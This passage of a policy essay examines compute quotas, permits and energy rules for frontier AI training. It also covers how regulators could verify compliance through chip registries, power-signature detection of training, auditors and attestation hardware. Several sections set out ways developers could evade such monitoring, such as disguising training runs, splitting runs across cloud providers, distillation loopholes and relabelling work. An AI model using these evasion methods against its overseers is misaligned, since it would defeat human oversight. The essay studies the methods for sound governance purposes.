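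Singapore has offered at least 200 MW of new data-centre capacity through a competition, with more for projects that use new kinds of green energy. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 200 MW could run about 133,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's estimated training compute in about 108 days. Singapore could add AI safety to its criteria, for example by favouring applicants that let outside auditors inspect their logs. Since the applicants compete, some might offer more than the minimum. But companies that disliked the conditions could build nearby. Epoch AI already lists a site at Nusajaya, just across the border in Malaysia, with computing power equivalent to 280,000 H100s. The competition also takes place before a data centre opens, so continuing inspections would be needed to check that the winners kept their safety promises.

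To connect to the grid in Ireland, new data centres have to provide new renewable generation, as well as generation that can run on demand. The pressure on the grid is extreme in Dublin, where data centres account for nearly 80% of local electricity demand, according to Tanner and colleagues. An AI safety condition could require each site to show that it can halt a training run at short notice. But Ireland's energy condition partly works against that aim, because a site with its own generators is harder to shut down from outside.

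Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has gone further and created a separate customer class for businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts of installed capacity to running a cryptocurrency system for payment. It can reject a connection request that contains incorrect information. It can also apply different cost rules if it finds, within five years of connection, that a customer who declared another use is doing this kind of computing. This is a useful precedent because it shows that a utility can ask what a customer's computers do and set its terms accordingly.

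A customer class for frontier training would be harder to police than one for Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners use machines that can do little else, so an inspector can recognise them, but AI chips can train a model one day and serve users the next. The utility would need help from an AI regulator with access to the site's logs, and it would probably have to treat frontier training as an intermittent activity rather than a permanent type of customer.

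Grid operators can also arrange for large customers to use less power at busy times. Tanner and colleagues describe a trial at an Oracle data centre in which software slowed or paused less urgent AI jobs, cutting the site's power by 25% for three hours without harming service. In an emergency, a government could use similar arrangements to interrupt training, which can usually wait, without stopping other work at the site that hospitals and banks may depend on. The operator would have to identify the training jobs in advance. A safety order would also have to name the run to be stopped, because a 25% cut in the site's power might not stop it.

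### What energy reporting can add

The European Union has the most extensive reporting rules. Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more must report their energy performance to a central database, which publishes only combined figures. A site's efficiency doesn't show whether it is running a search engine or training a dangerous model. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) calls the rules a good first step, but says that even for environmental purposes they need binding targets for efficiency and renewable energy. Germany has set some binding targets of its own. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* explains that German data centres of at least 300 kilowatts must get half their electricity from renewable sources, rising to all of it from January 2027.

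The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model consumed, and the EU's AI Office can demand the records without notice. Energy use is one factor that can put a model in the Act's "systemic risk" category, which brings further testing and security duties. This is probably the closest existing link between electricity and AI safety law, but it sets no limit on training.

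If a developer doesn't know how much energy a model used, the Act allows it to estimate the figure from the compute, but such an estimate can't serve as an independent check on the compute the developer reports. Ebert and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't mention energy for inference, and that its confidentiality rules keep the model-level figures from researchers and the public. Several years of data on measured energy use could still help a regulator set a first cap.

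### Moratoria on new data centres

Some local governments in the United States have gone beyond setting conditions and temporarily stopped new data centres. According to Columbia Business School, these moratoria, rising household bills and long waits for grid connections are among the pressures leading developers to look for power before choosing a site. Many are considering private sources such as small nuclear reactors.

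A moratorium in one county mostly moves construction elsewhere. A national one would act more like a cap on total power, since companies could keep using their existing sites. They could also replace their chips with more efficient ones, so their compute could still grow by about 40% a year. That would still restrict the industry, whose new computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The moratorium would also apply to hospitals' and banks' data centres, unless the law exempted them. It wouldn't stop a company from moving chips from serving customers to training, so the largest run could keep growing for some time.

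### Taxing electricity instead

A government could tax electricity use instead of capping it. In 2024 the economists Hebous and Vernon-Lin of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed a tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. At the average US emissions rate above, that is equivalent to a substantial carbon price of about $140 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

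A tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, the IMF economists' figure, would add little to the cost of training. The tax on a 100 GWh run would be $5.2 million. The run's 69 million chip-hours would cost about $139 million at $2 each, the rental price used in DeepSeek's well-known cost figure, so the tax would add less than 4%. In the earlier auction example, a permit for the same 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million. An electricity tax would have to be about 70 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than thirteen times the IMF economists' figure, to match that. If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, the $0.052 tax on a 10^26 FLOP run would fall to $1.9 million after three years.

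Bornstein and Bedi accept that the tax could reduce electricity use, but object that it would unfairly charge data centres running on clean power and encourage companies to move abroad. The government could answer the first objection by taxing clean electricity at a lower rate. That would make the tax a better climate policy but a weaker safety policy, because the source of the electricity doesn't affect how dangerous a model is.

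## Could compliance be checked, and how might developers avoid the limits?

A utility can collect an electricity tax by reading meters. To enforce a compute quota, a regulator also has to know how many chips a company has and how much training it did on them. To enforce a minimum share of compute for safety, the regulator has to know what the work was for as well. Chips are fairly easy to count, but the purpose of a job is usually clear only to someone who can see the code or talk to the people who wrote it.

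| Method | What it can show | What it misses | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns chips and where they are | What the chips do; unregistered chips | A company's total capacity | Needs a law, but little new technology |
| Cloud billing records | How many chips each customer used, and for how long | The purpose of the work | Customers' identities and spending | Providers already keep them |
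| Developers' reports | Compute behind each model | Whatever the developer leaves out | Development methods | Usable now |
| Power readings | Whether training is probably under way, and roughly how much | Which model, and why | How busy a site is | Meters exist; detecting training is still research |
| Auditors inside the company | The purpose of individual jobs | Work that staff hide from them | Code, plans and results | Partly in use |
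| Whistleblowers | Deliberate cheating | Violations that few people know about | Whatever they report | Usable now |
| Network monitoring | Whether a declared job is the one that ran | Chips outside the network | Possibly users' questions and the answers | Research |
| Secure hardware (attestation) | A signed record of what a chip ran | Older chips; skilled tampering | Very little, if it works | Limited versions exist |

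### Chip counts, bills and reports

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement under which anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so no unregistered cluster could finish a frontier run by itself. A registry would also let the regulator calculate the most compute a company could use. For example, 100,000 H100s can't perform more than about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, even running constantly at full speed. Knowing this maximum would help a lot in enforcing a quota on all of a company's compute, but much less in enforcing a quota on training, because the company may have used the same chips to serve customers.

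Cloud providers record chip time for billing and monitor their equipment. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this data is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job used and judge whether it was large-scale training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But without the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test.

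Some frontier developers own their data centres or work very closely with the company that does, so their cloud records are little better than self-reports. US providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to remote use of chips, and providers might then have to check who their buyers and end users are, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). A domestic quota would need similar checks on American customers.

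Developers' own reports are more useful when a regulator can compare them with other records. If a registry and billing data show that a company used 100 million chip-hours, but its reports account for only 85 million, auditors can ask about the other 15 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the whole problem into two tasks for inspectors, confirming that the declared uses are true and confirming that no uses have been left out.

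### Detecting training from outside

During training, chips compute, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre and wrote software to detect this cycle. From five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, but a regulator can attach one to an existing site and doesn't have to trust the operator.

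Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a regulator that checked 100 data centres every day would get about 37 false alarms a year, which inspectors could probably follow up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had reported in April 2026 that nobody had published false-alarm rates for this kind of test. The 0.1% figure now provides an estimate, but it comes from simulated data, and other computing jobs with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

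Measurements closer to the chip are also accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a power probe on a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. Their software recognised training with 98.2% accuracy without access to any code, data or model. They also designed ways to disguise training, using their knowledge of an earlier version of the software, and the improved version caught 43–87% of the disguises it hadn't seen before.

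The largest of these tests used eight chips, so the tests are weak evidence about clusters of 100,000. A cloud provider could use the chips' readings to check its customers today. But a developer that owns its chips could falsify the readings, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware before relying on them.

Whether evasion is worthwhile depends largely on how much it costs to disguise training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that many tests of this kind would be easy to fool, perhaps by making training 20% slower. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguise that worked best against their software required 93–267% more compute in small-scale training. On the earlier figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million in chip time and $70 million in permits. A disguise that adds 20% to the chip time would cost $28 million,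 which is less than the permits, while one that adds 93% would cost $129 million, which is more. The higher figure has better evidence, but a developer might find a cheaper disguise that nobody has tested. A developer that couldn't get permits at any price might also pay the higher cost.

Even perfect detection of training would not be enough to enforce a permit scheme, because training is legal under the scheme and the regulator needs to know how much took place. Based on the H100 figures in the energy section, a run that used 100 GWh could have performed from about 0.6 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could therefore use power readings to catch a developer that reported a tenth of its training, but not one that exceeded its quota by 10%. Power readings are better suited to checking a claim that a site does no training.

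### Auditors and whistleblowers

Someone inside the company can often find out what a job was for. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access for auditors. At the lowest, they see only public information. Above that, they can ask the company questions or have it run tests, as the evaluation group METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. METR has also had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic. At the highest level, auditors are embedded in the company and work alongside its staff.

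Embedded auditors could check that a computing job labelled "customer service" really served customers. But they would also have access to the company's most valuable secrets, and they might become too friendly with the people they supervise. The AI Futures Project recommends vetting auditors and agreeing on their access in advance. It also suggests using AI for some of the work, because an AI auditor's memory can be wiped after it reports its findings. That would protect secrets, but somebody would have to make sure the AI auditor was reliable.

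Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are relatively simple and have precedents in other fields. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance of at least one report. If only five know, the chance falls to 23%. Automated research could make whistleblowing less effective, since fewer employees would need to know what the company's AI agents were doing.

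### Network monitoring and secure hardware

Network monitoring uses a device called a tap to record the data that passes between chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives the example of a server that is supposed to answer users' questions. The tap would log each question and answer, and a separate cluster would rerun some of the questions to see whether the answers match. If 1% of the logged answers were false, a random sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

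That calculation holds only if rerunning an honest job gives the same answer, which isn't always true of today's systems. Both sides would also have to trust the tap and the second cluster. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require redesigned equipment.

A chip with secure hardware could instead produce a signed record of its own work, a process called attestation. Some recent chips already have a related feature, confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how a developer and an evaluator could use this feature to run an agreed test on a private model. The evaluator would learn the result without seeing the model, and the developer wouldn't see the test questions. Confidential computing probably isn't secure against every government, though. Experts disagree about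 whether stronger hardware that rival countries could rely on can be built. The most optimistic think it could be in mass production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

A domestic quota probably doesn't have to wait for that hardware. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within one country. That seems reasonable, because a government can demand records, protect whistleblowers and prosecute executives who lie, but has much less power over a foreign state.

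### Dividing one run into several

If a rule covers only runs above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could split a larger run into pieces below that size and run them, one after another or at the same time, on several cloud accounts or providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transaction to avoid an anti-money-laundering reporting rule.

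Their remedy also resembles banking rules. Cloud providers would verify their customers' identities and send anonymised reports of large jobs to a central body, which would look for jobs that could be parts of the same training run. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. They consider it enough to force a cheating developer to take three years or more, by which time its model would be out of date, and don't expect to make evasion impossible.

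This argument rests on assumptions rather than a test of a working system, and providers still share little information with each other. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that newer training methods make it more feasible to divide a run between providers, because the parts need to exchange data less often. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

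MIRI found a similar gap in its own proposed agreement, which would have let an evader connect many clusters that were each too small to register. It now proposes that clusters with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed chip memory also have to register. MIRI estimates from a simulation that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites, which would give whistleblowers and inspectors many chances to discover the operation.

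A quota on a company's total compute removes most of the reason to split a large run into smaller ones, because ten small runs need as many permits as one run using the same amount of compute.

### Moving effort to later training or inference

A developer can also use less compute for initial training and more afterward. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that when governments first proposed compute thresholds, experts expected initial training to take about 99% of a model's training compute. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, relied much more on later training, which outside observers estimated took 10–20% of its training compute. It also performed better when it used more compute per question. Its small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the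 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's failed SB 1047.

Counting later training is a straightforward remedy, but inference is more difficult. If models keep learning while people use them, a rule that counts all training could also count every customer's question. *Keep the Future Human* defines a separate measure for inference, the rate at which a system uses compute as it produces outputs, so a regulator could limit that rate without treating inference as training. A cap on a company's research compute, like the one in SB 27, would cover inference by the company's own research agents but not customers' use.

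### Learning from another model

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce a capable model with relatively little new compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn of a "distillation loophole" in rules that count only the new model's training. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from its more powerful R1 model, but the well-known cost figure for V3 leaves out the compute used to develop R1.

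The loophole also matters outside the United States. CNAS (2026) argues that each new generation of US models that Chinese developers distil brings lasting gains to China's AI industry. Casper and colleagues found two earlier sets of counting guidelines. The European Commission's 2025 draft counts teacher models, but the guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, don't.

### Counting compute across a model's history

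The most thorough remedy is the broad rule from *Keep the Future Human*, which counts the compute behind everything that went into a model. It traces this "compute causal graph" back through every model that generated training data, and stops where a person has significantly changed the material.

Casper and colleagues propose a narrower rule. A developer would count all the compute it spent on the project, including failed runs and its own teacher models, as well as what it bought from others. It could leave out models and data that were already freely available, because anyone can start from them and records of the compute used to make them are often poor.

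For example, a developer trains its own older model further, partly on data generated by a larger model it also owns. The developer uses a free model from another company to sort the data.

| Source of compute | Final run only | Casper and colleagues | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Training the older model | – | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
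| Writing the data | – | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Training the larger model | – | 30 × 10^25 | 30 × 10^25 |
| Training the free model | – | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | **1 × 10^25** | **37.5 × 10^25** | **39.5 × 10^25** |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the new model escapes scrutiny if only the final run counts, but its compute is almost four times the threshold under either of the other rules. Counting more than the final run is sensible here because the new model may have gained much of the larger model's ability.

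Counting inherited compute in full works badly for a quota. If the developer trained the larger model under the permit scheme, it has already used permits for those 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If it then made ten smaller models from it, the developer would need permits for another 3 × 10^27 FLOP that no chip ever performed. A quota should count each operation once, when it takes place. In the example, the developer would then need permits for only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $10.5 million at the earlier price. The regulator could charge for inherited compute only where nobody held permits for it, for example because the older model was trained before the scheme began.

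Both versions leave some awkward cases. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so a strict causal graph would link almost every new model to many others. The exemption for free resources creates a loophole, because a developer could release a half-trained model publicly and then leave its compute out of the count. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should still count anything they released themselves in the previous six months or so. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it does know what it paid, so Casper and colleagues recommend a separate cost threshold as a backup.

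### Relabelling work

Developers could also call capabilities research "safety research" to claim an exemption. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage safety testing. Their proposal would require developers to list each activity in a report, show how they calculated the compute and justify every exemption in enough detail for an auditor to check.

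For a minimum safety share, the AI Futures Project suggests an alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the results would improve the company's main models, and the regulator could then adjust the required share. This would keep secrets inside the company, but the estimate would be subjective, and companies would lobby over it just as they might over their risk multipliers. Power and chip readings couldn't settle these disputes, because a safety experiment may involve exactly the same kind of training as a capabilities experiment.

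### Stockpiling and hoarding

A limit with a known start date encourages companies to rush work before it takes effect. California's SB 27 would start capping research compute less than four months after its sponsors presented it. Seferis and Fist put a typical frontier training run at about 100 days, so a company with enough free chips could fit in one more run before the cap. It could also generate training data in advance, as it might before a temporary pause.

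Counting the compute used to generate data, even data produced before the limit begins, would remove some of the benefit of generating it early. A shorter delay before the start date would also help, but it would leave less time to hire auditors and write the rules. Stockpiling chips is a problem mainly for quotas on purchases, because under a quota on use, extra chips don't entitle a company to more training. MIRI would have governments locate and register existing chips when a limit begins, so that companies couldn't keep an uncounted reserve.

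Under a permit system, a company might buy permits just to block a rival. In the first auction example, developer B paid $280 million for four permits. A rival that expected to lose more than that from B's next model could profit by outbidding B and leaving the permits unused. Expiry dates wouldn't prevent this, because the rival never intended to use the permits. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would help. The regulator could also require companies to return permits they don't plan to use, so that it can sell them again. A regulator that only wants to slow AI development may not mind unused permits, but it would still have reason to worry about one company shutting out another.

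### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these counting problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute. US law already regulates banks and insurers similarly, partly because their products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier AI.

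Once a company is covered, it no longer matters whether it trained one large model or ten small ones, or whether a failed run counts towards the next model. The regulator can also supervise matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company guards its algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say what duties the companies should have, but a quota on total compute would fit this approach well, since the regulator would need to know only how many chips the company has and how much they ran.

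The main gap is that a small company could distil a large company's model without reaching the spending trigger. If the trigger were $1 billion, a developer could spend $50 million and produce something close to a frontier model without being covered. The rules could make the large company responsible for preventing large-scale copying of its models, but it can't do much about a competitor abroad. A company might also split its spending between several legal entities. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer, and a spending rule could do the same.

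SB 27 combines both approaches by covering only companies that meet both a $1 billion spending test and a 10^25 FLOP model test. The spending test exempts smaller developers, and the model test exempts large companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI. Because both tests must be met, the law still doesn't cover developers that distill models cheaply.

### Does monitoring become surveillance?

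Some critics object to this kind of monitoring on principle. They objected most loudly to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–Chinese agreement on AI, and called the measures in it an "Orwellian dystopia". Plan A would require chip factories, large chip buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules resemble those for medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must also register and accept inspections. Banks already check their customers too. It adds that when the US government required chipmakers in January 2026 to verify certain customers and their physical security, there was hardly any public protest. Ordinary laptops and phones would be exempt, at least unless the world began producing far more of them.

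The reply is convincing about registries and inspections, which affect a small number of large companies, but less convincing about individuals. The medicine rules also put patients' prescriptions into a database that every doctor in the state can search, so they show that such monitoring is common but not that it is harmless. Astral Codex Ten concedes that Plan A has drawbacks, including much heavier regulation of the chip industry and a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

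The privacy risk varies greatly between methods. A network tap on a customer-facing service could record every conversation, while a power meter doesn't record anything users type. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to operations that use thousands of chips for months, and keep the data confidential during analysis. A regulator could reduce the risk further by starting with chip counts and power readings, and using more intrusive methods only when those don't match a company's reports.

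A separate danger is that a government able to switch off any data centre might use that power against a company it disliked, even if it never read any conversations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the monitoring equipment. That would make abuse harder but slow the response to a dangerous training run, so the law might allow one official to order a short emergency stop that lapses unless a court extends it.

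## What would happen to smaller developers?

Even a government that never misused its powers could harm small companies, because large ones can more easily afford permits, audits and reports. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about AI regulation in general in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), accusing some AI executives of wanting rules that would create a government-approved cartel, safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. A compute quota strengthens the argument because it makes the right to train a model scarce and lets the richest company outbid others for it.

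Bornstein and Bedi expect their scheme to help small, efficient companies, which could sell spare allowances to wasteful ones and use the money to buy chips or stay in business. Small developers might also gain if a limit held back the leaders. The AI Futures Project says its compute shares would apply equally to all frontier companies, which could give developers outside that group time to catch up.

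### Which developers would a quota cover?

Very few companies can pay for a frontier training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates and finds that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 cost in 2023. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute for Grok 4, would cost about $700 million at the chip prices used earlier.

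Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A company that could afford only the final run would have to learn the earlier steps from someone else.

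A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers including the French company Mistral and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only two of the models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, although several had no estimate. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have covered about a dozen developers, and one of 10^26 only a handful. Training runs are growing, though, and Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold meant for the leaders would soon cover many developers behind them.

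Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows how much each could use for its own research if a law let it use only 5% of its compute for that purpose.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five's total | 5% of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 87,000 |
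| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 79,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 60,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 50,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 31,000 |

These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The industry is also becoming more concentrated without any quota. Five large technology companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A quota should therefore be judged by whether it would speed up or slow down this trend.

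### Would a small company have permits to sell?

A hypothetical start-up used 10^24 FLOP last year, about a thousandth of what Bornstein and Bedi estimate OpenAI uses to answer customers. Its use has been tripling every year, so it needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP this year. At the earlier auction's price of $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, permits cost $0.7 million per 10^24.

If the government auctions all the permits, the start-up has to pay $2.1 million for the ones it needs. Under grandfathering at 80% of past use, it gets free permits for 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP and has to buy the rest for about $1.5 million. It would have permits to sell only if it cut its use by more than a fifth from past levels. A company founded this year would get no free permits because it has no past use.

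Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark also depends on past use, although it looks more promising for an efficient company. The start-up's two-year average is 0.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if its hardware needs 20% less power than the benchmark, its allowances cover only 0.83 × 10^24 FLOP, and it again has to spend about $1.5 million.

If the start-up had stopped growing at 10^24 FLOP, it would have a surplus worth $175,000, while a company a thousand times larger with equally efficient hardware would have one worth $175 million. Small companies also probably aren't more efficient in this sense. Most rent their chips, so their power use depends on the cloud provider's hardware, and the largest customers often get the newest chips first.

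Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances only to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP. A company below that level is exempt, so it has no allowances to sell. The regulator could let it join voluntarily, but the company would then have to pay for measurement and reporting.

Equal shares would leave small developers with surplus permits to sell. If five companies divided ten permits equally, each would get two, and a company that needed only a tenth of a permit could sell the other 1.9 for $133 million. Bornstein and Bedi rejected equal shares because they would harm large companies. Equal shares would also encourage people to found small companies just to claim permits.

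### Would a limit on the leaders help the rest?

A limit that exempted smaller developers could considerably narrow their gap with larger ones. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese challengers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over roughly a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion, 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. If OpenAI had to cut research from half of its compute to a tenth, those ratios would fall to about 7 and 5. A percentage limit on every company wouldn't change their order, since OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much research compute as SpaceXAI.

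Challengers might gain less than this suggests because they learn from the leaders. They read the leaders' papers, train on the answers of the leaders' models and copy methods that work, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. A rule that made leaders use 70% of their compute to serve customers would also lower the price of AI services, which would help businesses that buy those services but hurt challengers that sell them.

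### Outbidding and hoarding

Christoph argues that trading would direct scarce compute to its "highest-value uses". But a bid reflects what a permit is worth to the bidder, which may include the value of keeping a competitor out.

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this problem for patents in 1982. Suppose a leading AI company earns $10 billion without competitors, but would earn only $6 billion if a challenger got enough permits to train a competing model. The challenger would earn $3 billion. The leader would pay up to $4 billion to keep the challenger out, while the challenger would pay at most $3 billion to enter, so the leader would outbid it for the permits even if it had no use for them. In 1989 Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder showed that large companies could have a similar reason to hoard pollution permits.

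Excluding a challenger is harder when there are more leaders. If two companies would each lose $2 billion to the challenger, neither would pay $3 billion to stop it, and each would prefer the other to pay. The frontier has about five large developers, so it seems fairly unlikely that one of them would buy up permits just to block a newcomer. It becomes more likely if the newcomer would threaten one leader's business in particular. The leader also doesn't need to buy every permit. If a competitive model takes three of the ten permits, others can keep the challenger out by holding eight.

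A rule that unused permits must go back to the regulator would make hoarding more expensive. The leader could get around it by using the permits on a pointless training run, but at the earlier prices it would pay about $139 million for chip time as well as $70 million for each permit.

Who holds the permits also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies that include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Giving permits to data-centre operators would make supervision easier, but it could let Google decide how much its competitor Anthropic may train. Giving them to developers would avoid this problem.

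### Compliance costs by size

Whether compliance costs favour large companies depends on what the rules require. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, excluding certification. The upper figure is about 0.02% of what MiniMax spends on research compute, but it would be 7% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500,000.

Serious safety testing costs much more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests a rough figure of $25 million for a large company, or a thousandth of the cost of a giant training run, which it assumes is at least $25 billion. For a $700 million run, the share would be 3.6%. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and could still easily afford the testing, but $25 million would equal 18% of MiniMax's spending on research compute.

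Risk multipliers would increase this disadvantage. Suppose a developer that can't document its safeguards gets a multiplier of 1.5, while one that passes a full evaluation gets 0.8. At $70 million per permit, passing saves $49 million for each 10^26 FLOP. A $25 million evaluation then pays for itself only if the developer trains more than about 5 × 10^25 FLOP during the period. A smaller developer with equally good safeguards would save money by skipping the evaluation and paying the higher rate.

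The actual cost for small developers would probably be lower, because less capable models need fewer tests. Astral Codex Ten puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test several companies' models, at only $5 million and $15 million. A regulator could use auction revenue to pay for evaluations by groups like these, which would remove much of the advantage of being a large developer.

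### Four groups of smaller developers

**Near-frontier challengers** have the most to lose, because they are large enough to fall under a quota but too small to outbid the leaders. Counting only final runs toward the quota could make this worse. In the example, permits add about 50% to the cost of a run. Final runs took 23% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 10% of OpenAI's, so the quota would add about 11% to MiniMax's bill and 5% to OpenAI's. A company that copies what works needs fewer experiments, so final runs take up a larger share of its spending. The evidence for this pattern is thin, because Z.ai's share was only 12%, and so was MiniMax's once Denain and Wu left out its video models. A quota on all research compute would avoid the problem.

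**Start-ups that build on other companies' models** would rarely need permits. A quota would affect them mainly through the price of using those models. A cap on inference would raise that price, while a cap on training might lower it by leaving more chips free to serve customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* finds that falling compute costs can reduce these firms' profits even though their customers gain. More expensive compute might therefore leave some of them no worse off, while their customers lose. A quota that drove out model providers would be a greater threat to these start-ups because they would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

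**Academics** already use far less compute than any likely threshold. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that researchers without industrial compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems, and discusses this as a threat to academic freedom. A quota on companies wouldn't change that.

Exempting academics could make the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that about half of the past training improvements it examined could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. Exempt researchers could therefore keep finding better algorithms, and the companies under the cap could use them.

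**Open-weight developers** range from Meta to much smaller companies such as Mistral, whose largest model on Epoch AI's list used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These developers can't easily pass the cost of permits on to people who download a model for free. They might also get high risk multipliers, because they can't monitor a published model or take it back. For a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 0.8 would raise the permit bill from about $11 million to $21 million.

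A minimum share of compute for customers would suit open-weight developers even less. Their models mostly run on other people's chips, so a developer could have millions of users and still fall far short of 70%. The regulator could give credit for outside use, but nobody has reliable figures for it. The effects would also spread to other small developers, because start-ups and academics who can't afford to train a model depend on somebody publishing one. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) describes a dramatic rise in the use of efficient open-source models, with compute still the most significant bottleneck.

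### What happened after fishing quotas

Governments have used tradable quotas in fisheries since the 1980s, and ownership has usually become more concentrated. The United States introduced them for surf clams off its Atlantic coast in 1990. The fleet shrank from 128 boats to 59 within a few years, and the scheme set no limit on how much quota one owner could hold.

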